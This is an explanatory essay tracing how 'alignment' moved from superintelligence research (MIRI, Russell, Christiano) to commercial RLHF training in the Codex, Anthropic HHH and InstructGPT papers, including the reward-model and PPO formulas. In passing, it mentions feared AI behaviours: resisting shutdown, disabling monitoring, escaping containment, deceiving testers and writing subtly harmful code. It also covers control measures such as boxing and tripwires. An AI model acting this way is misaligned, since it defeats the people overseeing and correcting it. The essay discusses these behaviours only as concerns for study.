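# Calling commercial post-training "alignment": how the usage arose and why it is disputed

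## What did "alignment" mean before chatbots?

"Alignment" is the work of getting AI systems to pursue what people want. The researchers who adopted the word in 2014 were concerned with doing this for machines more intelligent than any human, which nobody yet knew how to do. Since about 2021, AI companies and many machine-learning papers have used the same word for the training that turns a raw language model into a helpful, inoffensive assistant, now a routine step in making a product. Critics say the newer use makes product work sound as serious as the older research and lets a company present it as progress against a danger to humanity. Defenders reply that such training does make a model do more of what people want, that its methods grew out of the older research, and that the word never had one fixed meaning. The writings of 2014 to 2018 largely support that last point, although most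 of the early meanings required much more than a polite assistant.

### From base model to assistant

Developers build a language model in stages. In pre-training, the first and largest stage, the model learns from an enormous quantity of text to predict the next piece of it. The resulting base model has picked up grammar, facts, programming languages and some ability to reason, because all of these help with prediction, but it simply continues whatever text it is given, whether that is a recipe or a racist rant. Given "What is the capital of Peru?", it may well continue with "What is the capital of Chile?", because the web is full of quizzes.

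Post-training is all the later training that shapes how the model behaves for its users. Developers often start by training the model to imitate sample conversations in which an assistant answers well. Many then use reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The model writes two answers to the same request, and a person marks the better one. The developers use many such comparisons to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which of two answers people will prefer. The language model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and the developers adjust the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The reward model stands in for the human judges, who could never read so many answers.

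The general scheme predates the products. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) at the AI laboratory DeepMind split the task in two. A reward model learns from the user's feedback what to achieve, and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) teaches the agent how to achieve it. They assumed that a machine can learn a user's intentions accurately enough from feedback, and that for many tasks people can judge a result more easily than they can produce it.

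Another term used throughout the dispute is "capability", which means what a model is able to do, as distinct from what it tends or tries to do. For example, a base model might be able to translate a Finnish letter but respond to a request for a translation by inventing three more requests. It has the capability to translate the letter but lacks the tendency to do so when asked.

### Friendly AI and the control problem

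Concern about how to make AI behave well is much older than the term "alignment". Leike and colleagues trace it to Isaac Asimov's robot stories of the 1940s, in which robots obey three built-in laws and the plots arise from flaws in those laws. The research program owes much to Eliezer Yudkowsky (2001), who in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* tried to work out the design of a benevolent, or "Friendly", artificial mind. He defined the field by the conduct it was meant to produce, "human-benefiting, non-human-harming actions" in AI systems advanced enough to make real-world plans. The definition did not specify whether that conduct came from good motives or from something else, such as tight restrictions. His employer, then called the Singularity Institute, later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

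The philosopher Nick Bostrom preferred the term "the control problem" in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Economists speak of a principal-agent problem when one party relies on another whose aims may differ, and Bostrom found two of them in AI. According to *Superintelligence 13*, a reading-group guide to the chapter, the first is the familiar one between a sponsor and the employees who build the system, and the second is a new one between the developers and the AI. Bostrom divided possible solutions to the second problem into two groups. Capability control limits what the AI can do. Developers might cut it off from the outside world ("boxing"), deliberately keep it weak, or set tripwires that shut it down if it exceeds some limit. Motivation selection gives the AI goals that people find acceptable. An essay from the think tank IEET explains that either kind has to be in place before the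 system becomes superintelligent, because afterwards the AI might have a decisive advantage over anyone trying to correct it.

### How the word came in

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of a standard AI textbook, suggested the term "the alignment problem" to MIRI in a conversation in 2014, according to an account written years later from MIRI's side. The account says that Russell and the institute both wanted a replacement for "Friendly AI" as the field became respectable, and that both disliked "control problem". MIRI liked his suggestion, and the two began to use it in public. The dates fit this account. MIRI's drafts of a new research agenda still used "Friendly AI" on October 23 but used "aligned AI" by November 20. *Of myths and moonshine* (Russell, 2014), an essay published on November 14, called for intelligence "provably aligned with human values".

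Who coined the term is less certain. Yudkowsky (2015), in *AI alignment*, an encyclopedia entry on his site Arbital, credits Russell with "value alignment problem". But the co-host of a later event asked Russell about this and reported that he denied coining the name. Shapiro and Shachter had written about "value alignment" in a little-cited 2002 conference paper, and before the switch MIRI had written in its own drafts of systems "reliably aligned with the intentions of" their programmers. Nate Soares of MIRI skimmed the institute's side of the story and said that it did not quite match his memory. All this is recollection and hearsay, but the pieces are compatible, since Russell could have recommended a word to MIRI that he had not invented.

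In the same account, MIRI admits that it and Russell had understood "Friendly AI" differently and carried the difference over into "alignment". Russell saw the task as giving an AI good goals and making it defer to people, while MIRI saw it as getting good results by whatever technical means worked, including boxing. MIRI also dropped "value" from "value alignment" so that nobody would mistake learning human values for the whole problem.

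MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014), published on December 23, introduced the agenda *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014). The agenda gave "alignment" its first formal sense at the institute, defining an aligned system as a smarter-than-human one "that reliably pursues beneficial goals". It divided the work into three challenges: building an agent that reliably pursues the goals its makers give it, specifying goals that are in fact beneficial, and making sure the agent will help its programmers correct it, since the first version is bound to contain mistakes. Much of the proposed research was mathematical, including work on how a machine should reason about a world that includes it.

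Soares and Fallenstein also demanded strong assurance that a system was aligned. It would not be enough for a system to seem to meet the three challenges. People would need a theoretical understanding of why they could trust it, and extensive testing backed by intuition could not replace that understanding. To illustrate, they cited a 2002 experiment in which Bird and Layzell used a search algorithm to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. The algorithm turned tracks on the circuit board into a makeshift radio that picked up the signal from nearby computers. A simulation restricted to the features that seemed relevant would not have revealed this. A superintelligent system could also deceive its testers.

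MIRI soon began using the term more loosely. By July 2016, when Taylor and colleagues (2016) set out a second agenda closer to ordinary machine learning, MIRI was using "aligned" as shorthand for alignment with the interests of the system's operators. This no longer included benefit to humanity, though MIRI never gave that up as its eventual aim. The new agenda's approaches were to specify objectives better and to design systems that do little damage when the objective is slightly wrong.

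Paul Christiano, the researcher who would later narrow the meaning of "alignment" further, was still avoiding the word and called his blog *AI Control*. In *AI "safety" vs "control" vs "alignment"*, Christiano (2016) ordered the three terms from broadest to most specific. He defined control as keeping AI systems from competently pursuing the wrong thing, and value alignment as understanding how to build systems that share human preferences, which included clarifying what those preferences are. Arbital's *Scalable AI control*, which also used the term "control", argued for immediately starting experiments on techniques that would keep working as systems grew more capable.

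Christiano switched from "control" to "alignment" in 2017, after an email discussion among about a dozen people who used these terms. Rob Bensinger of MIRI had proposed that everyone use "AI alignment" as a synonym for Bostrom's control problem. Bensinger later explained that he had meant only the second principal-agent problem, the one between people and the AI, which was how Christiano had been using "control". Christiano had no strong feelings about the label, so he went along with the others and his blog became *AI Alignment*. In 2018 the word appeared in the titles of a widely read newsletter and a research forum. By then it was the name of the field, though people in the field had not agreed on what it meant.

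### Four definitions

Russell's version, value alignment, concerns the match between a machine's goals and human values. He argued in 2014 that engineers give decision-making systems an objective to maximize, but the objective may leave out something people care about, and a powerful optimizer will often push whatever was left out to an extreme. Like King Midas, the machine's owner gets exactly what he asked for. Russell added that the problem would need solving "even for relatively unintelligent AI systems" working among people. This matters for the later dispute because it shows that one of the word's first users did not reserve it for superintelligence.

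Two years later, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) stated the problem mathematically in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, as a game between a human and a robot. Both receive the human's reward, but only the human knows at the start what earns it, so the robot has to learn what the human values from what the human does. The researchers proved that a human who acts as if alone does not play this game optimally and can do better by teaching the robot. Russell has explained the same idea with a household robot that watches its owner make coffee. The robot should learn that the owner wants coffee, not start wanting coffee itself. He has also rejected the idea that value alignment means installing one approved moral code. In Noema's *Human-Compatible AI*, he says that nobody he knows in the field believes in a single universal set of values to put into the machine.

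The outcome sense, which comes from Yudkowsky, is much wider. He defines AI alignment as the overarching research topic of developing sufficiently advanced machine intelligences "such that running them produces good outcomes in the real world". He calls both "advanced" and "good" placeholders for ideas still under debate. Strictly, this defines a field of study rather than a property of a machine, and he includes even attempts to estimate how fast an AI might gain in capability. An earlier draft in the revision history on LessWrong, a discussion site that now hosts the entry, gives nearly the same definition under the heading "value alignment theory", so the boundary with Russell's phrase was blurred from the start. Yudkowsky's metaphor for alignment, that a rocket has to be pointed somewhere once it is built, is narrower than his definition. He also disliked the term "AI safety", because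 engineers have no separate theory of bridge safety for building bridges that stay up.

In April 2018, Christiano published a definition under which an AI, A, is aligned with an operator, H, when "A is trying to do what H wants it to do". This is intent alignment, and it concerns only A's motive. If A buys apples because it believes H likes them, but H prefers oranges, A is still aligned. Teaching A more about fruit or about H would make it a better assistant without making it more aligned. Christiano called the definition extremely imprecise because it is unclear what it means for an AI system to intend anything, and because the objective that shaped a system may differ from what the system aims at. Evolution, for example, shaped humans for reproduction, but few people try to have as many children as possible. He thought that for a very weak system, the question of what it intends might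 make no sense.

Seven months later Leike and colleagues asked, "How can we create agents that behave in accordance with the user's intentions?" The wording is close to Christiano's, but the test is now behavior rather than motive. They formally defined a solution as a policy (a rule that selects the next action based on everything so far) whose behavior accords with what the user intends. They also treated alignment as a matter of degree, and aimed for justified confidence that new systems were more aligned than current ones. They were already applying the word to ordinary software, since their examples of misaligned objectives include BLEU, a common score for machine translation that produces degenerate output when a system optimizes it directly.

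Even so, the failures they hoped to eliminate were far more serious than bad manners, and included agents that resist being switched off, disable their monitoring or break out of containment. They wanted methods that would still work on systems with superhuman performance. They warned readers not to treat the proposal as a plan that would achieve alignment if carried out.

### A harmful order

Suppose an operator tells an assistant to write messages that pose as a bank and trick pensioners into handing over their passwords. The assistant understands the order, has no purpose of its own, and does the job well. The table shows whether the assistant is aligned under each definition, and whether it would be if it had refused.

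| Sense of "aligned" | What has to hold | It writes the messages | It refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value | Its goals match human values | Not aligned, unless only the operator's values count | Aligned, unless only the operator's values count |
| Outcome | Running it turns out well | Not aligned | Aligned, as far as this case goes |
| Intent | It is trying to do what its operator wants | Aligned | Not aligned with this operator |
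| User's intentions | Its behavior accords with what the user intends | Aligned | Not aligned |

The exception in the first row comes from the mathematics. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues begin by asking for a machine whose actions maximize value for "the humans in its environment", who presumably include the pensioners. But their game has only one human, whose reward is the only measure of success. If that human is the fraudster, a robot succeeds by learning what he wants and doing it. The outcome sense has to be extended to cover this case, since Yudkowsky wrote it for machines far more advanced than one that writes letters. The same verdict applies if we imagine a system so powerful that a single bad order could do lasting damage on a large scale.

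Christiano's own explanation is ambiguous on this point. His formula refers to what the operator wants, yet he also describes the problem as getting an AI to "try to do the right thing". The two are roughly equivalent if the operator is decent, but if the operator is a fraudster, the formula taken literally makes the obedient assistant the aligned one. Leike and colleagues saw this difficulty but didn't address it. They wrote that the questions of whose preferences an agent should serve, how to weigh one user's preferences against another's, and when the agent should disobey were all outside the scope of the paper "despite their obvious importance".

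Philosophers soon took up the omission. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) distinguishes alignment with instructions, intentions, preferences and values, and warns that even clearly expressed intentions may be faulty. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) goes further, arguing that because instructions, intentions and preferences can all be misinformed, irrational or unethical, an AI that serves them faithfully can bring about bad outcomes, and the choice of principles for it becomes a social and political question. Neither work treats alignment with a user as worthless, and the second calls it a possible stepping stone.

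The definitions also disagree about other cases. An assistant that tries to help but misunderstands a harmless request is aligned in Christiano's sense, but its behavior does not meet Leike and colleagues' definition. If engineers keep a hostile system in a sealed box and take only useful proofs from it, the system is not trying to do what anyone wants. Research on the box still counts as alignment research in MIRI's sense, because the box helps ensure that running the system turns out well.

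The refusal column matters most for commercial assistants, whose makers train them to refuse requests like the fraudster's. Under the two user-centered definitions from 2018, such a refusal makes the assistant less aligned with the user. Christiano's definition can allow the refusal if the company counts as the operator, but then "aligned" means aligned with the company. Under Anthropic's 2021 criteria, "helpful, honest, and harmless", refusing such requests would be part of what "aligned" means.

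Researchers were arguing over the gap between the two senses in 2018, four years before ChatGPT. Christiano objected that the outcome sense was too broad. Under it, alignment research would include preventing an AI from causing a catastrophe in a physics experiment, and also learning the physics. Others answered that his narrower sense excluded urgent problems, such as helping people understand their own values and protecting those values from manipulation by other AIs, and subtly implied that these problems mattered less. Christiano conceded that he should not have used a definition to rank research priorities, but he kept the definition. His critics also worried that readers who had learned the word from MIRI would expect a promising approach to alignment to solve far more than Christiano had in mind.

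## How did AI labs come to call assistant training alignment?

The new usage first appeared in print between July 2021 and April 2022, in papers and announcements from OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI had released GPT-3, a large language model, in 2020 and was selling access to it. Anthropic was a new company that employed several former OpenAI researchers. Both companies had staff who had worked on alignment in the older sense, and these people explained at some length what they now meant by the word and why they were applying it to their existing models.

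### A misaligned code model

In this usage, "misaligned" appeared before "aligned". In July 2021 Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, introduced OpenAI's Codex, a language model further trained on public computer code. A separate production version powered the programming tool GitHub Copilot. Most of the paper is about how well Codex writes short programs, but in a section on hazards they called the model misaligned because subtle bugs in a prompt led it to write worse code than it could.

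"Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code," the paper that introduced Codex, took its idea of alignment from Christiano's intent alignment. It ran into a difficulty he had foreseen, that it is unclear whether such a system intends anything. The paper considered it more accurate to describe Codex as "trying" to continue its prompt than as trying to help. To measure alignment, it replaced intent with a test of what the model could have done instead.

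"Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code", OpenAI's 2021 paper on Codex, uses the vocabulary of alignment for a reason that came from the older research. The researchers were looking for problems that greater capability would not fix and might make worse, since these are likely to be the most serious in the long run even if they do little harm now. In their tests, the gap between the code Codex could write and the code it did write grew with the size of the model. They expected little harm from Codex itself, but they worried that a later and much more capable model, trained on users' approval, would write code that looked good even on careful inspection and yet did something harmful.

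In an appendix, Chen and colleagues also described RLHF as a technique that had already improved the alignment of language models, citing work from 2020 on summarizing text. They added that a fully aligned code model would be a significantly more helpful coding assistant. So by the summer of 2021, OpenAI's researchers counted feedback training as alignment work and considered an aligned model a better product. But they used "fully aligned" only for a model that nobody had built. They thought people would especially need tools for understanding a model's inner workings to tell whether it was fully aligned, since its behavior might not show this.

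### Helpful, honest, and harmless

In December 2021, Anthropic's *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues) defined an AI as "aligned" if it is "helpful, honest, and harmless" (HHH). Amanda Askell had developed this conception. The team chose the three words because they are simple and memorable and seem to capture most of what people want from an aligned AI.

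Askell and colleagues described a helpful assistant as one that clearly attempts the task, asks for details it needs, and ideally redirects a misguided request, such as one for a website written in assembly language. An honest assistant is, at a minimum, accurate and calibrated, so it is right 80 percent of the time when it claims 80 percent confidence. It must also be honest about its own abilities rather than just imitate what a humble expert would say. A harmless assistant is not offensive or discriminatory, politely refuses requests such as help building a bomb, and takes care with advice that could have serious consequences. Askell and colleagues granted that what counts as harmful varies between people and cultures. They wrote that whoever deploys an assistant must take responsibility for how alignment is defined and how far the assistant has attained it.

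None of these criteria involves how powerful the AI is. An assistant that can't do lasting damage can still meet or fail all three, which made the definition usable for the language models of 2021.

The experiments were deliberately simple. Two of the researchers wrote a 4,600-word prompt containing 14 invented conversations with a good assistant, and placed it before the user's input. None of the conversations showed the assistant refusing a dangerous request or resisting manipulation, yet the models often avoided harmful behavior, apparently because the examples had given them a character to continue. On a small test in which models chose the better of two responses, the prompt raised accuracy, and accuracy rose further with model size. The largest models lost little or no performance on other work such as programming, so their "alignment tax", the performance given up to make a model aligned,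 was negligible. The team could also train the prompt's effect into a model, which then no longer needed the prompt.

They then laid some groundwork for RLHF by comparing two ways of learning from people: imitating good answers, and learning to score better answers above worse ones. Scoring worked much better where quality comes in degrees, as with summaries, but made little difference where an answer simply passes or fails.

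Askell and colleagues expected prompting to have significant limitations as an approach to alignment. They wanted a model to be honest about itself, but a prompted model might only imitate honest-sounding text from its training data and still falsely imply that it could book a flight.

Anthropic's researchers also found that "behavioral alignment" tends to improve with model size. Five months earlier, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI had reported that misalignment grew with size. Both findings can be correct, because Anthropic scored the choices a model made, while OpenAI compared a model's usual work with its best. A larger model may well give better answers and still fall further short of what it could do. But a reader who saw only the word "alignment" in the two papers would have thought they contradicted each other.

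### What the definition left open

In an appendix, the Anthropic team tied the three words to a more general idea of alignment as how much two agents' rankings of outcomes overlap. If A wants only for B's desires to be satisfied, A is maximally aligned with B, even if A is mistaken about what B wants or unable to carry out its plan. This is close to Christiano's view that an AI can be aligned even if it mistakenly buys apples for someone who prefers oranges, except that alignment now comes in degrees.

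The argument connecting this idea to HHH depends on the word "always". Askell and colleagues thought it would be difficult for an assistant to always try to serve a group's best interests, tell its members the truth and avoid harming them without also being highly aligned with the group. That is plausible, but any test covers a limited number of situations, and an assistant might do well in those for some other reason, including the imitation they had worried about with prompts. The meaning of "helpful" also changes, from making a clear attempt at the task in the main text to trying to serve people's best interests in the appendix. A man who asks for a flattering review of a hopeless business plan would get different responses under the two definitions.

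They were open about what the account did not settle. It did not say:

- whether the relevant rankings are people's preferences, their idealized preferences, their wellbeing or ethical judgments
- how far such rankings are objective
- whether an AI should be aligned to its users, its developers or humanity
- how to combine the rankings of people who disagree
- how to define "overlap" precisely
- how many different agents could count as maximally aligned.

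They did not expect certainty on any of these questions and hoped progress would not require it. But they warned that developers who train such systems may have to make choices that implicitly assume particular answers.

Anthropic did take a position on conflicting interests, a question Leike and colleagues had set aside. It argued that a single AI very probably cannot be maximally aligned with any two different people, because their desires will clash somewhere. An assistant that refuses to help someone build a bomb to use on others is to that extent unaligned with that person. By the same reasoning, an assistant that will not write the fraudster's messages is less aligned with him and more aligned with the pensioners. Anthropic concluded that developers have to know whom they are asking the assistant to be helpful, honest and harmless towards.

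The team considered a fourth H, "handleable", for an assistant that would always respond to people's feedback and carry out their instructions as intended. They compared this to corrigibility, MIRI's term for an AI's readiness to accept correction. They called handleability a good candidate but said it followed from the other criteria, because an assistant that isn't handleable is less helpful and more harmful. Honesty also followed from the others, but they listed it separately because it deserved particular attention, while they left handleability in the appendix. Of the four properties, handleability was the closest to what had worried the first people to use the word "alignment", so leaving it out of the slogan made the new definition look further from the earlier research than the team's thinking actually was.

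The appendix ends with security. Since it may be impossible to guarantee that an AI is fully aligned, Askell and colleagues also wanted systems that would do limited damage if they turn out not to be aligned. Such a system might always avoid certain very bad actions, resist tampering, make decisions people can inspect, and fail safely and conspicuously. They had not chosen the HHH criteria with security in mind, and they emphasized that it might take additional work. MIRI, which used the word "alignment" more broadly, would have counted much of that work as alignment, while Anthropic treated it as something to be done alongside alignment.

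They also wrote, of training a model to be helpful, honest and harmless, "we are not claiming to have achieved this ..." They feared that people might use progress on alignment as an excuse for carelessness, or assume that someone had already dealt with the problem. They could even imagine people distorting the three words in "intentionally Orwellian ways".

### The word reaches a product

On January 27, 2022, OpenAI introduced its customers to the term "alignment" in *Aligning language models to follow instructions*. The post announced that InstructGPT, a set of models trained with RLHF, had become the default on the company's API, the service through which outside developers use its models. OpenAI described its aim as making the models "safer, more helpful, and more aligned", and presented the release as the first application of its alignment research to its product. By "aligned" it meant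 aligned with users. GPT-3 was not aligned in this sense because it had learned only to predict text.

OpenAI's description of the models as "more aligned" was accurate but limited, and the company added that they were far from "fully aligned or fully safe". They still made up facts and produced toxic text. Learning to follow instructions may also have made them easier to misuse, since some instructions are harmful. OpenAI wrote that solving this would require models that refuse certain requests.

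The full paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022), followed in March. It borrowed Anthropic's wording to describe its goal of making language models helpful, honest and harmless. But OpenAI let this version of InstructGPT give harmful or dishonest responses when users asked for them, and the paper called the model's readiness to follow harmful instructions perhaps its greatest limitation. The two companies now used the same words, but OpenAI's model would probably have written the fraudster's messages, while an assistant that met Anthropic's criteria would have refused.

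### Why start with current models?

Askell and colleagues argued that anyone who can address a problem directly needs a good excuse for not doing so. Alignment researchers once had an excuse, because there were no general-purpose, highly capable AIs to study, but the team argued that language models had changed this. People can type anything into an assistant, so it can fail in many ways, and researchers can see where they have made progress and where they have not. They can also compare techniques on the same system to find the simplest and most effective. The team told people who regarded alignment as speculation, or as a distraction from the harms of existing AI, that a helpful, honest and harmless model would reduce those harms too.

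Anthropic's 2021 paper "A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment" acknowledged that some of the researchers most concerned about alignment expected extremely capable AIs to pose a qualitatively different problem, and it shared their concern. It proposed first aligning models at the current level of capability as a baseline, then studying how the methods scale and trying hard to break them. If Anthropic and others kept failing, they would at least have identified the hardest problems, and the failure would be a persuasive argument for more alignment research and for more caution in building and releasing larger models.

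Ouyang and colleagues gave similar reasons. Alignment research had mostly been abstract, or confined to toy problems and public data sets, whereas a product with customers gave them "a clear empirical feedback loop of what works and what does not". They also noted that RLHF is a component of several proposals for aligning superhuman systems, including the one by Leike and colleagues. Their example was earlier work on summarizing whole books. People find it hard to judge such summaries directly, and they would have the same difficulty supervising an AI more capable than themselves.

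A further reason was economic. Training the largest InstructGPT model with RLHF took less than 2 percent of the computation used to train GPT-3, and the team found a way to avoid most of the loss in performance on other tasks. Both results mattered to the team because of the "alignment tax", the extra computation and lost performance that can come with aligning a model. If the tax is high, the developers of some future, very capable system will be tempted to skip alignment. On this argument, a technique is good for long-term safety if it keeps the tax low and customers like the result.

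The team conceded that by working on current systems, they were not directly facing the alignment problems that arise only with superhuman ones. This considerably weakens the argument about feedback, because a feedback loop corrects only the errors that somebody notices. Soares and Fallenstein had feared a system that deceives its testers, and Chen and colleagues had imagined code whose flaws escape a careful reader. In both cases the feedback would be favorable. The loop could still expose methods that fail visibly, and RLHF might prove useful as one part of a larger scheme, but success with InstructGPT could not show that either danger was smaller.

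Ouyang and colleagues also anticipated the objection that this work was ordinary product development. In a footnote, they agreed that companies commonly fine-tune their systems on human data before deploying them, but wrote that those efforts aim for good performance on one company's specific use case, not progress in aligning general-purpose models. However, a general-purpose assistant soon became the companies' main use case, and outsiders could then hardly tell the two purposes apart from the work itself.

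### The alignment bonus

In April 2022, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) called Anthropic's RLHF "alignment training". Crowdworkers held conversations with the models and chose between two responses at each step. In one task, they asked for help with ordinary writing and questions, and picked the more helpful and honest response. In the other, they tried to provoke the model into bad behavior and picked the more harmful response, so that the reward model would learn to give such responses low scores.

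Bai and colleagues aimed mainly to make their model "helpful" and "harmless", two of the three terms in the definition published four months earlier. They did not set out to define these words and mostly let the crowdworkers interpret them as they saw fit. They did not focus on the third term, honesty, because they thought other methods might teach it better than human feedback alone. They nevertheless headed a summary of their results "Alignment with Human Values Has Many Benefits and Essentially No Cost to Performance". OpenAI's researchers had been more careful, writing in March that their procedure aligned a model to the stated preferences of a specific group rather than to any broader notion of human values.

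After the training, small models did much worse on a wide range of standard tests, a loss known as an "alignment tax". Models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters did better than before when they had to answer without worked examples, and equally well when they had a few. Bai and colleagues called such gains "alignment bonuses". A reward model trained mainly on helpfulness did much worse than chance at judging harmlessness, and vice versa, but one trained on both kinds of data could learn both.

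Bai and colleagues concluded that the training would probably make a model "more user-friendly and deployable", and they saw little reason to release one without it. This is an early and unusually plain statement that the aims of safety and commerce coincide, although Chen and colleagues had already said much the same about coding assistants. It was good news for anyone worried about the alignment tax, because companies need no persuading to improve their products. But a company with no interest in safety would also do this training, so the training alone is little evidence of a company's motives. Bai and colleagues had also found the bonus only for helpful and harmless conversation, and had not measured the alignment tax of providing the additional security that the 2021 appendix had asked for.

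### Who started it?

Two years later, some alignment researchers tried to work out where the usage had come from in the comments on Richard Ngo's *Defining alignment research* (August 2024), an essay on how to distinguish alignment research from capability work. Ngo had originally written that the alignment community itself had caused some confusion by describing models as more or less "aligned". A commenter disagreed. As they remembered it, the trend had started with OpenAI and ChatGPT (released in November 2022), nobody in the alignment community had really driven it, and most senior people in the field had been hesitant to talk that way. Ngo accepted the point and removed the passage.

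Someone corrected the commenter, pointing out that Bai and colleagues had used the word this way seven months before ChatGPT. Others cited the January 2022 InstructGPT announcement and the 2021 Codex paper. The commenter accepted that the usage was older than ChatGPT, but still thought that Anthropic had followed OpenAI's lead and that most of the field had opposed the usage. At least one other participant remembered many complaints at the time.

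The dates of the papers confirm the earlier chronology, but nobody in the exchange mentioned the paper by Askell and colleagues, which complicates the idea that Anthropic followed OpenAI. OpenAI was first to call one of its current models misaligned, but Anthropic published its definition of an aligned assistant almost two months before OpenAI announced that its own models were "more aligned". Which lab came first matters less than it seems to, because the two groups overlapped. Jared Kaplan, Dario Amodei and Sam McCandlish of Anthropic are listed as authors on the Codex paper, and Askell on the InstructGPT paper, for work they did while at OpenAI.

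The papers are harder to reconcile with the claim that nobody in the alignment community drove the change. InstructGPT was a project of OpenAI's alignment team, with Jan Leike as one of its leaders. Christiano co-wrote the InstructGPT paper, the Codex paper cites his definition of intent alignment, and Askell and colleagues thank him for helpful discussions. The commenter had allowed that Christiano might have contributed. Many people in the field may well have disliked the new usage, but some of the field's best-known members helped introduce it, so Ngo's deleted remark fits the record better than the objection that led him to delete it.

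## Is training a model to follow instructions alignment or capability work?

Whether building InstructGPT was alignment work depends more on what the training did to the model than on the fact that alignment researchers built it. If GPT-3 could already do what its users asked but didn't, then OpenAI changed the model's tendencies, and "alignment" is a reasonable name for that. If the training gave GPT-3 abilities it had lacked, then it was capability work, much like making the model bigger. Ouyang and colleagues described their method and results in enough detail for readers to test both descriptions.

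### Demonstrations and comparisons

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors as labelers after a screening test that checked, among other things, how they handled sensitive text. Most of the requests they worked on came from customers trying out earlier versions of the model, and the labelers wrote the rest themselves. Almost half of the requests were for a new piece of writing, such as a story.

The labelers first wrote good answers to about 13,000 requests, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers, a step called supervised fine-tuning. Then, for about 33,000 requests, the labelers ranked between four and nine of the models' answers from best to worst. Ranking four answers gives six pairwise comparisons and ranking nine gives 36, so the method yields many comparisons for little work.

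The team used the comparisons to train a reward model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). It takes in a request and an answer and puts out a single number, the answer's score. Training adjusts the reward model to make this quantity as small as possible:

$$\text{loss}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{\binom{K}{2}}\, E_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\sim D}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w) - r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

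Here $x$ is a request, $y_w$ is the answer the labeler preferred, and $y_l$ is the other answer. $D is the collection of comparisons, and $E$ is the average over it. The reward model, with parameters $\theta$, gives answer $y$ to request $x$ the score $r_\theta(x,y)$. Each ranking contains $K$ answers, which form $\binom{K}{2}$ pairs. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns the difference between two scores into a probability.

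Suppose the reward model gives one answer a score of 1.5 and another a score of 0.5. The difference is 1.0, and $\sigma(1.0)$ is about 0.73, so the predicted chance that a labeler will prefer the higher-scored answer is 73 percent. If the labeler does prefer it, the comparison adds $-\log 0.73$, or about 0.31, to the loss. If the labeler prefers the other answer, it adds $-\log 0.27$, or about 1.31, and training pushes hard to lower the first score and raise the second. Two equal scores mean even odds and add 0.69 to the loss whichever answer the labeler prefers. Since the formula uses only the difference between scores, the zero point is arbitrary, and the team shifted the scores so that the labelers' own demonstrations averaged zero.

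The labelers agreed with one another on about 73 percent of comparisons. Reward models trained on some labelers' choices predicted other labelers' choices about 70 percent of the time, nearly as well as one labeler's choices would have predicted another's.

### Reinforcement learning

In the last step the language model, which had by now learned from the demonstrations, wrote answers to about 31,000 customer requests. The reward model scored these answers without any help from the labelers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm called PPO adjusted the language model to increase the following:

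$$\text{objective}(\phi) = E_{(x,y)\sim D_{\pi_\phi^{\mathrm{RL}}}}\Big[r_\theta(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\phi^{\mathrm{RL}}(y\mid x)}{\pi^{\mathrm{SFT}}(y\mid x)}\Big] + \gamma\, E_{x\sim D_{\mathrm{pretrain}}}\Big[\log \pi_\phi^{\mathrm{RL}}(x)\Big]$$

The model in training is $\pi_\phi^{\mathrm{RL}}$, with parameters $\phi$, and $\pi_\phi^{\mathrm{RL}}(y\mid x)$ is the probability that it gives answer $y$ to request $x$. The starting model, $\pi^{\mathrm{SFT}}$, has learned only from demonstrations and stays fixed. The first average is over customers' requests and the answers that the model in training writes to them, together denoted $D_{\pi_\phi^{\mathrm{RL}}}$. Each answer counts for its score minus a penalty for drifting from the starting model. The penalty is zero if both models are equally likely to give the answer, and it grows as the model in training becomes more likely to give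 it. The penalty is meant to keep the model from giving odd answers that the reward model overrates. The team set $\beta$, which controls the penalty's strength, to 0.02.

If training makes an answer 1,000 times as likely as it was at the start, the logarithm of the ratio is about 6.9 and the penalty is 0.02 × 6.9, or about 0.14, which reduces a score of 1.0 to 0.86. The penalty cancels a whole point only when the logarithm reaches 50. In an answer of 250 word-pieces, that happens if each piece becomes about 22 percent more likely than before. The penalty therefore allows a good deal of change in long answers.

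The last term of the formula rewards the model for continuing to predict ordinary text well. $D_{\mathrm{pretrain}}$ is text from GPT-3's original training data, and $\gamma$, set at 27.8, controls how much weight this term gets.

This process trains InstructGPT to be truthful or harmless only through the labelers' choices, and the labelers' instructions changed during the project. When they produced training data, they prioritized helpfulness to the user. For the final evaluations, the team asked them to prioritize truthfulness and harmlessness instead, "since this is what we really care about".

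### What changed

In the main test, the labelers compared answers to requests from customers whose data was not used in training. They preferred the answers of the smallest InstructGPT model, with 1.3 billion parameters, to those of the full GPT-3, with 175 billion. When the models were the same size, they preferred InstructGPT's answers 85 percent of the time. A second group of labelers, who had produced no training data, had similar preferences.

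Part of InstructGPT's lead over GPT-3, though far from all of it, came from the way people used GPT-3. A base model does better if its input begins with a few well-chosen examples, and two of the researchers held a contest in which each spent an hour searching for the best ones. Labelers still preferred InstructGPT 71 percent of the time when every request to GPT-3 began with the winning examples.

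InstructGPT was also more truthful than GPT-3. In "closed" tasks such as summarizing, where an answer should contain only what the user has supplied, InstructGPT made something up 21 percent of the time and GPT-3 did so 41 percent of the time. On TruthfulQA, a test whose questions invite popular misconceptions, InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3. The exception was the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model, which did slightly worse on truthfulness than a GPT-3 model of the same size. People had preferred this small model's answers to those of the full GPT-3, so the answers people prefer are not always more accurate.

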